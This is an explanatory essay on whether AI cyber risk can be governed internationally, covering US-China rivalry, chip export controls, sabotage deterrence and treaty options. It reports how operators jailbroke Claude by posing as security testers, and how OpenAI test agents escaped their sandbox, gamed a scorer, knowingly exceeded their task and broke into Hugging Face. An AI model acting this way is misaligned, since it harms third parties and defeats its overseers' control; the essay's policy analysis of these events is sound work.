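# Can AI Cyber Risk Be Governed Globally? The US-China Race, Industry Money and the Prospects for Agreement

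## What AI cyber risk is, and what governing it would involve

AI cyber risk is the risk of harm to computer systems, and to whatever depends on them, from artificial intelligence that people misuse, that states use against one another, or that acts outside its instructions. It comes mainly from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and from the agents that companies build on them. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no help from a person. Breaking into a network is this kind of task. The attacker has to survey the machines, find a flaw, write code that exploits it, steal a password, move to the next machine and start again. This used to take skilled people days or weeks, which limited how many serious attacks there could be.

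A model that finds a flaw for an intruder can also find it for the owner, who may then repair it, so a plain ban is unattractive to almost everyone. Governments and their advisers disagree about what to do instead. Some think that competition between the United States and China rules out any binding agreement. Others think that only international limits, with outsiders checking compliance, would work. A third group would settle for a narrow arrangement between Washington and Beijing, and a fourth would start with a wider coalition that initially leaves both out.

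### Three sources of harm

Deliberate attacks are the most familiar source of AI cyber risk, and the best-known case is espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, reported that a group it labelled GTG-1002 had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small requests that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also hindered the operators by reporting stolen credentials that did not work.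 Both the attribution to China and the estimate of the AI's share come from Anthropic, which held the logs.

Less skilled intruders have followed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise since September 2026 in attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that connects an AI model to ordinary hacking tools so that it can plan a step, read the result and try again. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the NCSC found that these attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and did nothing an ordinary attacker could not have done by hand, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

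In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for much of the industry. Nobody had ordered the attack. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards off, in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no way out.

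According to OpenAI's incident report, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get to the internet through the internal server from which agents fetch software packages. Four days later another agent left a note on that server asking for a missing file, and other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May agents were using the server both as a message board and as a route to the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server. A monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to the activity the next day, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The traffic brought the server down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it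 knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July.

Within a day agents were back on the internet and had a new message board. The rest went quickly:

- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.
- On 11 July agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production machines. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.
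- By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced a break-in. OpenAI got in touch the following day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
- On 19 July an alert went off about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July the company worked out that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face too, and on 21 July it told the public.

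OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted more than 70,000 messages and files and roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 agents joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and turned to fooling the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early press accounts, such as Fortune (2026), said they were searching Hugging Face for the answers to the test. In their reasoning logs, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway.

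METR describes the inquiry's limits at length. Three people spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". The message counts come from a copy of the board and seem more reliable than any account of motive. OpenAI's own conduct is less disputed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

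METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Agents also went beyond the scope of the test 19 times in a cyber evaluation that the UK government's AI Security Institute began on 25 July. OpenAI says its GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of those events and another laboratory's models for the rest.

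Deliberate state use of AI against infrastructure is the gravest of the three sources of risk and the least documented. States have attacked infrastructure without AI. In December 2015 hackers cut the electricity to some 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours, and American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over the attacks on the Ukrainian grid. The evidence that states will use AI in this way so far consists of forecasts. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, and Smout and Piper report for Reuters that the NCSC regards China as probably the best equipped for such AI-powered operations. Criminals also use ransomware, so the forecast is not limited to attacks by states.

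The distinction matters for policy because a remedy for one source of risk may do nothing about another. A developer's safeguards can hinder a criminal who rents its model, but not a government that runs its own model. Better containment would have stopped the Hugging Face attack but would not have helped against GTG-1002.

### How capable the models are

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests advanced models, often before release. In 2026 much of the discussion focused on one of its exercises, "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attacker starts with some access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model can use up to 100 million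 tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that an Anthropic model announced in April 2026 had produced the first complete solution. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave higher figures for a newer version of the same model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested a Chinese model and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

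| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Complete solutions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 16 | none | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | – | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 11 | – | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, Beijing) | 17 | 1 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |
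| Strongest US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | up to 7 of 10 | UK AISI and CAISI |

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on this network. The exercise is easier than attacking a real network because there are no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to the end. Success shows that a model can take over a small, badly defended network once it is inside.

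AISI therefore built a harder test, "Zero Energy", which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has three separately administered Windows environments, automated protection on the machines and no planted attack route. The test took five months to build, and AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, the institute announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

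There are good reasons not to take this result at face value. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, one important Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models access to internal services that they should have had to work to reach. But other conditions held the models back. AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could all improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Most of these objections do not undermine the comparison between models, because the best performer on the old network made no progress on the new one. It is much less clear how the Astra models would fare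 against a real company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British business networks unaided.

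AISI has tried to measure how fast models' cyber abilities are improving by tracking the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The recent rate is hard to estimate because the test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

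### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026, a few days before the Zero Energy announcement. It took a range of services offline and by Saturday had confirmed a deliberate attack, which it described as "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Payments continued. The department said it had no evidence of a loss of personal data, though its investigation was still open.

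On the Monday, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and that the government was treating the attack as AI-enabled. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) notes that investigators had not established who was responsible. The government has not named a model, tool or method. Within two days, some press reports presented the use of AI as fact, with Engadget describing "an AI-powered hack".

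Burnham's inference is reasonable, but it is based on the intrusion's tempo. If AI-assisted intruders exploit the same weaknesses as everyone else, as the NCSC says, then speed and persistence may be the only visible signs of AI, and conventional automated tools are fast too. No one has said publicly whether the intruder was a criminal group, a state or an agent that had strayed from its task. Burnham added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no breakdown, and some of the increase may come from victims who have learned what to look for.

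### Why borders matter

Even if investigators identify the model behind an attack like this one, the evidence and the power to prevent another attack may be divided among three governments. British police can examine the victim's machines in Britain. The developer may be in California or Beijing, where a British court order carries little weight. The attacker may have run the model on rented servers in a third country, where only that country's authorities can seize the logs.

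AI cyberattacks already involve several countries and companies. In the GTG-1002 campaign, operators whom Anthropic linked to China used an American company's model against targets in several countries. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stored stolen material in an account on another company's platform and worked from a hijacked customer application on Modal, a cloud service. Kimi K3 makes the problem harder because its Beijing developer released it as an open-weight model. As TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains, this means the trained parameters are public and third parties can run the model on their own machines. No government can control those copies by putting pressure on the developer.

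Harm also spreads through shared software. In late 2026, British meat suppliers found their refrigerators warming overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets use across Europe, according to Pylas. Nobody has tied that attack to AI, but it shows that an attack on a software supplier can harm customers across national borders. A country with excellent rules for its own developers can still be harmed by models built elsewhere or by flaws in imported products.

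### A ladder of governance

Proposals for international action differ mostly in how much they ask governments to give up, and they fall into a rough order.

**Communication** is the least demanding option. Governments agree on whom to call when something goes wrong, and perhaps on what to disclose. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. They lower the chance that one side misreads an accident as an attack, without limiting what either side may build. An emergency line between Washington and Beijing would be one such measure. For a week after the Hugging Face breach ended, the company did not know that a test gone wrong had caused it. If the victim had been a ministry in a rival state, that week could have been dangerous.

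**Norms of conduct** are promises about behaviour, usually without inspections to check compliance. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The equivalent for cyber operations might be a promise not to use AI agents to attack hospitals or power grids.

**Shared testing standards** commit countries to measure models in the same way and accept one another's results. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 is a small working example between close allies. Burnham has proposed a broader "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would cover human control of AI systems, developers' reporting of risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit. AISI is due to publish draft international technical standards before the summit. As described so far,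 the compact combines norms with testing and does not limit what anyone may build.

**Verified limits** are restrictions on the development or use of AI that outsiders can check, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model or a ban on releasing models above a certain level of cyber capability. They are the most demanding form of governance, because a state must accept both the restriction and the inspectors. The closest thing to an inspection so far is METR's visit to OpenAI, but OpenAI issued the invitation, set the period under review and had the right to redact. An inspector enforcing a treaty would need much more independence from the party being inspected.

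A hotline that both sides answer may prevent more harm than a limit that one side quietly ignores, so a more demanding measure is not always better. Less demanding measures can also prepare for stricter ones, since the two sides cannot cap a capability until they agree how to measure it.

### Four tests of feasibility

Whether any of these steps is feasible depends on four things.

An agreement can be negotiated only if the governments whose participation matters prefer it to having none. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

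Any agreement must let outsiders tell compliance from cheating early enough to respond. OpenAI had the agents, the servers and the logs, yet it took a week after the intrusion ended to discover that its own systems were responsible. A foreign inspector would have far less access. Checking compliance with norms against attacks also requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out or controlled an operation. Nobody has yet done that publicly in the DWP case.

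A rule can be enforced only if someone can impose a penalty that outweighs the gain from breaking it. Within one country, a regulator can fine a company or close a service. States can punish each other through sanctions, retaliation, or withdrawing something they were providing, but all of these require a culprit whom other governments are willing to name.

*Can it be done in time?* An agreement that takes effect after the capability has spread governs very little. The Manchester summit falls almost a year after the Zero Energy result. At AISI's February 2026 rate of doubling, the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle would grow nearly sixfold in that time, though the rate may not hold and AISI warns against treating it as a prediction. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' cyber skills during 2027. The United States and China took about a year to get from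 their first high-level talks on AI dangers, in California in 2023, to their agreement on nuclear command, which was a single promise with no inspectors.

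## The case that great-power competition rules out binding agreement

People who think a binding agreement is out of reach see nothing odd in the year that Washington and Beijing needed to settle a single promise about nuclear command. In their view each government wants an advantage over the other more than it wants protection from a danger they share, and more skilful diplomacy would not change that. Their argument has four premises:

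1. A lead in AI is worth a great deal, militarily as well as commercially.
2. Limits weigh more heavily on a country that obeys them than on one that cheats.
3. Cheating is easy to hide.
4. The armed forces and spy agencies on both sides want the offensive cyber tools that a limit would deny them.

If all of this is true, either governments will refuse binding limits, or they will sign and the less scrupulous one will pull ahead while the other complies. The second outcome could leave the compliant government worse off than if it had never negotiated, whereas a refusal to sign would waste only the time spent on talks.

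### How well the premises hold up

The high value of a lead depends partly on a prediction about AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors. The first country to achieve this might turn a lead of a few months into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, and then into weapons its rivals could not counter. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics they discuss, doubt that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small gap is no longer reassuring once AI systems do research at machine speed.

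Nobody can settle that dispute yet, but the argument about cyber operations doesn't depend on superintelligence. An intelligence service with a six-month lead in AI models can find flaws in a rival's networks and establish access that remains after the lead ends.

The worry about cheating comes from the difference between the two political systems. An American company that secretly broke a cap would have to hide it from its staff, its investors, Congress and the press. A Chinese company that broke one with its government's blessing would have fewer people to hide it from. From Beijing's perspective, a cap on computing power would instead be unfair to China, because it would preserve the position of the country that already has the best chips.

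How easily a country could hide cheating depends on what the agreement limits. The largest training runs need enormous data centres, which are hard to conceal. A limit on what a model can do would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to test the model, and a copy is easy to hide because it is only a set of files. Whether better verification methods could solve this is an open technical question.

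On military demand, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber commands exist to spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, even in quiet times. This is an inference from the commands' mandate, though the GTG-1002 campaign is consistent with it. Dual use makes the problem worse, because a ministry that wants to keep an offensive model can truthfully say that it also uses the model to find vulnerabilities in its own networks.

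The premises are therefore strongest against limits on capability and much weaker against an emergency hotline or a shared testing method, since neither of those would require a government to give up its lead.

### Washington's refusal

Donald Trump gave the bluntest official refusal on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. According to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026), he said Americans "oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". SI (super intelligence) is his administration's term for advanced AI. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

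The speech stated policy and offered little argument about cheating or verification. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) gives the usual reason for the policy, citing Trump's repeated warnings that wide-ranging international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

Trump does accept some international arrangements. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, Japan, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he also called for cooperation on super intelligence, according to a Chinese foreign ministry account summarised in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global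 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Trump will therefore work with partner countries and talk to China, but he will not accept outside rules on what American companies build.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, comes closer to making the argument from competition. At the end of September, Trump and Xi agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up an incident channel. McGuire thinks this modest result may already be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief matters because if China had no hope of catching up, it might settle for limits on the United States, which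 could then slow down without risking its lead.

McGuire still sees some value in talks. He thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and could serve as a confidence-building measure. His judgement is also about the current relationship, so it does not rule out agreement if relations change or a worse scare occurs.

### Beijing's suspicion

China's leaders do not publicly treat agreement as impossible. At the previous APEC summit, in South Korea in 2025, Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that would set rules and treat AI as a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the United States and China to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

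Sceptics in Washington can fairly answer that Beijing would give up little by doing any of this. A new organisation in Shanghai would add to China's influence, and inspectors could not verify a general commitment to human control. Beijing has its own reasons for distrust. Chinese officials turned the 2024 talks in Switzerland towards export controls, and that complaint has since grown.

In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry said the Americans were stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue and repeated that China places "equal emphasis on development and security". That position leaves little room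 for a deliberate slowdown. Xi's proposals, as Dawn and EconoTimes report them, cover shared rules, technical standards and human control, but not a slower pace. As long as American chip controls stayed in place, Beijing would find a pause hard to distinguish from containment, because China is behind and would be agreeing to stop catching up.

### The rule on chips in overseas data centres

The newest of those controls is the US restriction, in place since the early 2020s, on exporting its most advanced AI chips to China. It can look like common sense in Washington and aggression in Beijing. Chinese companies found another way to get computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that they could not lawfully buy the chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest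 importers of such chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, moved to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a certain amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country on a restricted list. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

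The drafters tried to anticipate evasion. Linked data centres are counted together, and access through a middleman also counts. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, and operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Separately, most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence.

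The US government presents all this as routine. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, and the rule describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls". If China may not buy a chip because of what it could do with the computing power, it makes little sense to let China rent the same power from abroad.

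Chinese officials object mainly to the rule's reach outside the United States. A Malaysian company renting computing time to a Chinese customer must now ask Washington for permission, although neither party is American. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called this "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", and said that it ran counter to understandings between the two governments. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The timing must have made the rule more objectionable to Chinese officials, because it arrived less than two months after the two countries' leaders had agreed to talk about AI dangers and days before they met again.

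The rule's legal history also gives Beijing grounds to question US commitments. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill in Congress to extend its powers. BIS now maintains that the restriction has covered rented computing since 2023. The US government worries about Chinese cheating, but it has reinterpreted its own rule after the fact, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what would stop it from doing the same with a treaty.

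Some of what Beijing perceives as hostility may be disorder in Washington. BIS, unusually, announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split inside the government. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University similarly blamed domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles", though he also called the policy "technological containment".

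Export controls appeal to those who think agreement impossible because the controls do not require China's consent. But they burden friendly countries. The rule put licence requirements on chips going to Singapore and the United Arab Emirates soon after both had signed the San Francisco declaration, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Controls also do little about existing models, because using a frontier model for an attack takes far less computing power than training one, as the low cost of the Zero Energy runs suggests. Tighter controls may slow the next Chinese model, and with it the next open-weight release, but anyone who holds a current model could still use it.

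### Deterrence by sabotage

The most ambitious alternative to a treaty is to threaten rival projects directly. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Two parts of their strategy are conventional, namely keeping dangerous chips and capabilities away from terrorists and staying competitive with China. The third is deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

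The argument is that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has a strong reason to wreck the project before it succeeds, because the rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system and will endanger everyone if it doesn't. According to the theory, the rival knows this and so does not make the attempt.

A state might escalate sabotage in steps, starting with covert operations that spoil a training run, moving on to open cyberattacks, and bombing data centres only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain in advance which developments would provoke which response, with a fully automated intelligence recursion as the clearest trigger. They also want governments to avoid hardening their AI projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

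For sabotage to work, each side must be able to see what the other is building, reach it and act in time, and must be willing to risk a war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that most of these conditions could be met in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Mazarr later restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the chip supply chain is fragile. Both sides may be right, since sabotage could delay a particular training run without disabling a national programme.

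RAND's argument about incentives is harder to answer. If a state would lose its AI project whether or not it raced, it might as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a determined rival. The threat forces the rival to spend money on protection and gives it a reason to prefer less alarming methods, and its refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. This is a more modest claim than the original one, because slowing a rival and confirming its hostility does not amount to deterring it.

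The two sides also disagree about when to strike. Mazarr sees no obvious threshold, and he and his colleagues feared that each government would watch the other with near-paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence can work with vague red lines. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would bring retaliation. The example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice an attack on the grid, while an intelligence recursion would happen inside a company's data centre. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the difficulty of watching a rival's progress its main objection to MAIM.

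Hendrycks and Khoja respond to the charge of instability by arguing that the race itself creates the danger, and that MAIM would channel impulses that states will have anyway. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but the US-China case is so frightening because China could answer with nuclear weapons, which the comparison leaves out. They are more convincing when they say that fear of a rival's breakthrough would exist without their doctrine, but they have not shown that announcing a readiness to attack would calm that fear.

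Hardening is a further problem for MAIM, because companies have strong reasons to improve their security, if only to prevent theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore works best while the data centres holding the world's most capable models remain fairly easy to break into. That conflicts with the aim of reducing AI cyber risk, since criminals could use the same openings and both governments would have another reason to build offensive tools.

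A policy of mutual sabotage would also make accidents more dangerous, because a government that found stray agents like OpenAI's inside one of its laboratories would have good reason to see the intrusion as the first step in an escalation.

MAIM is also hard to reconcile with the case against agreement. If cheating is easy to hide, a government cannot know when to sabotage its rival. A government that can see enough to know this can probably also check compliance with at least a limit on very large training runs. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this point. They write that minimal versions of MAIM need no treaty but that the more stable versions include verification and enforcement, and they describe deterrence as a path towards cooperation. People who cite MAIM as a substitute for agreement leave out these parts of the proposal.

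### Defence as a substitute

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, would reverse much of this. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. America would keep investing and watch Chinese progress closely, but it would put most of its effort into making itself resilient, through dispersed and well-defended data centres, much stronger cybersecurity, and preparations for running essential services in a degraded state. Two other RAND publications support a similar approach. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also see resilience as a way to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats the competition partly as a marathon, in which a country's score is its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse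 and disruption.

Mazarr's confidence depends on his forecast that advanced AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country suddenly gains absolute power. Cyber capability has not always looked gradual, as the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to the Astra models on the Zero Energy test showed. The jump does not refute his forecast, because a single test with a pass mark can make steady improvement look sudden, but it does mean that defenders may get little warning.

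Developers can let defenders use the strongest models first. A developer holds a new model back from general release and offers it to software makers, banks, power companies and government agencies, which use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers get a comparable tool. This doesn't require any foreign government's agreement, and it protects against criminals, hostile states and stray AI agents, which few other measures do.

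The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts and what defenders do with it. The Decoder reported in 2026 that open-weight models had matched the frontier cyber performance of four months earlier. A large software company can fix many flaws in four months, but a hospital running old equipment may not manage to install the fixes in that time, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what the flaw was. Finding more flaws also doesn't get organisations to install the fixes they have already neglected, and familiar weaknesses were enough for the recent AI-assisted attacks on Britain.

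Someone also has to choose which defenders get access first. An American developer, under pressure from its government, will probably start with American companies and close allies. A utility in Brazil or Indonesia might not get access until attackers already had an equivalent model, and a Chinese utility might never be offered it. Beijing would have reason to suspect that American intelligence agencies were among those with access, since a model that can find holes in an American bank's software can also find them where the same software is used abroad.

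## The case that only verified international limits can work

Supporters of a treaty think that every national measure leaves gaps, as early access for defenders probably would. A country that acts alone bears the full burden of its rules but still faces danger from places where they don't apply. Supporters conclude that governments must accept the same limits together and let outsiders check that everyone complies.

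### How rivals undercut national rules

If Britain required three months of cyber testing before any new model went on sale, American and Chinese companies could launch elsewhere first, and British businesses would complain that their competitors already had the product. A start-up might register in Dublin or Dubai instead of London. Ministers would soon face calls to shorten the wait. Meanwhile, intruders abroad would keep using whatever model they liked against British networks.

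The United States has far more control, because most of the leading developers are American, but fear of China has a similar effect there. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Trump answered calls to slow down by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Companies that want lighter rules don't have to invent this fear, which even some supporters of stricter rules share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports regulating his own industry, but he told ChinaTalk that people who warn that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down are "absolutely correct".

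The companies face the same problem with one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it using a standard puzzle from game theory. Each company would prefer a slowdown by all of them to a slowdown by none, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others decide, so they all carry on. Within one country, a legislature can solve this by binding every company at once. No legislature has authority over both the United States and China, so advocates want a treaty to bind both countries.

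The argument has merit, but it understates the power of national rules. In 2026, American export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models completely for several weeks, and officials' concerns led OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). A single government can evidently hold back some of the world's most capable models when their makers are within its reach. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, asks whether the United States could therefore set the pace alone, since it is the only country that can produce a true frontier model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from.

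None of this would help against an open-weight model that is already public, such as Kimi K3. A country can reduce the harm its own developers cause, but it can do much less about foreign models or those already released. That is a good reason to want international limits, though governments may not be able to get them.

### Whether a treaty would escape the same pressures

If rivalry and lobbying can stop a government from passing a domestic law, which it could repeal the following year, they may also stop it from signing a treaty, which is harder to leave. In the United States, treaties are in some ways more exposed to lobbying than domestic laws. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can usually drop them. Neither kind of agreement would achieve much without a domestic law binding American companies, which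 would give those companies' lobbyists another chance in Congress.

Advocates can reply that a developer that opposes a three-month wait for fear of being overtaken would lose that objection if its competitors had to wait too. This probably explains why rival chief executives have publicly endorsed coordination. But a shared limit answers only one of the industry's objections. A cap on training would still reduce developers' revenue, and a chipmaker would sell fewer chips under a worldwide cap than under a national one. Armed forces would still object to losing offensive tools.

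Advocates disagree about where to start. The AI Futures Project's long-range plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In its later proposal for the United States, the group says the reverse may be better in practice, with domestic rules first and then an attempt to extend them abroad. That seems right to the extent that a government that has never inspected its own developers has little to offer in negotiations about inspecting another country's.

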